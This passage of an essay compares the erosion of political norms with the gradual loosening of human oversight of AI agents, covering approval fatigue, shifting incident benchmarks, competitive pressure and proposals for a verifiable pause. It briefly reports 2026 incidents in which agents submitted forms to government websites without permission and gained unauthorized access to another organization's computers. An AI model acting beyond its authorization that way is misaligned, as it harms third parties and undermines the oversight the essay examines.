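In the experiments by Pillai and colleagues, rereading headlines about misdeeds made people slightly more lenient toward them. A user who approves hundreds of harmless requests may become less careful in the same way, but unlike someone rereading a headline, the user also gets new information. If an agent completes 300 actions without a fault, its fault rate is probably below 1 percent. Extending that confidence to rare disasters is dangerous, because an agent that causes a catastrophe once in 100,000 actions would almost certainly get through the first 300 safely.

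Leading companies could change what other companies consider acceptable. Valentim and colleagues found that statements by mainstream German politicians eroded a norm more than similar statements by radical ones. If the same is true of AI companies, one with a reputation for caution would influence others more by relaxing a rule than a reckless competitor would. Anthropic has argued that regulators should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The argument may be right, since a person who can intervene when it matters is more useful than one who approves actions without reading them. But Anthropic also sells the agents, and a smaller company could cite its position without providing any of the monitoring that Anthropic recommends in place of approval.

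The reference points for judging AI incidents may already be shifting. In Grillo and Prato's model, a leader can gain support by doing less harm than people feared. Anthropic described the cases in its October report as significantly less severe than the incidents it had disclosed in July and September. After the September disclosures, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the summer attack on the AI company Hugging Face "is still the most severe event we've seen", according to Condon. Both statements may be accurate and useful to readers, but they also make the summer's worst incidents the standard of comparison. A year earlier, an agent that submitted forms to government websites without permission might have seemed alarming by itself.

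Like the Republican leaders who hesitated to condemn Trump alone, an AI company acting as a gatekeeper may hesitate to slow down alone. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a slowdown, and that Altman told his staff he might try to coordinate a pause with competitors, though agreement could be difficult. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also wants the world to have the option of a verifiable pause. Verification would help because each company would be more willing to stop if it could see that the others had stopped. The US government could impose a slowdown on all American companies, but Condon quotes Trump as saying that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

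The 2026 evidence is strongest for backlash. People react fastest to political violations that nobody can mistake for ordinary politics, and unauthorized access to another organization's computers is similarly hard to explain away. Letting an agent run for an hour instead of half an hour is much less conspicuous. The companies' response is therefore weak evidence of whether they or their customers would notice a gradual loss of supervision. Backlash can also fade, as it did in South Korea, where the public's judgment of the martial law decree softened within two years even as courts punished the former president. If the same happens with AI, researchers who want the convenience back will push to loosen the restrictions on internet access once the incidents of 2026 are no longer news.

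### Where the comparison breaks down

AI autonomy differs from democratic politics mainly in having no settled earlier norm to erode. American politicians had conceded lost elections for generations before 2020, so there was a clear standard to measure change against. Agents like Claude Code are only a few years old, and the rule that a user approves each action began as a product's default setting. Users who turn it off may be working out a sensible standard for the first time. Anthropic found that nearly half of agents' actions on its public platform were in software engineering, where people can test the results fairly easily. Standards developed there may not suit medicine or finance, where mistakes can be much harder to detect.

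An agent's reliability also gives people a legitimate reason to change their standards. People check agents to prevent harm, so a check that no longer prevents any is no longer justified. By contrast, the reason for conceding an election doesn't depend on the candidate's record, because the transfer of power has to work every time. The closest political parallel might be a ban on a type of voting machine, which officials could reasonably lift once the machines had proved accurate.

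Commercial competition can lower a company's standards without anyone becoming used to risk. Suppose two companies would each prefer that both check their AI agents thoroughly, but either would lose customers by doing so alone. Both may then check less while still believing they should check more. Surveying their engineers would reveal no normalization, and trying to change their attitudes would achieve little. A requirement that applied to both companies could restore thorough checking immediately. If the engineers had also come to see less checking as normal, the companies might comply only on paper.
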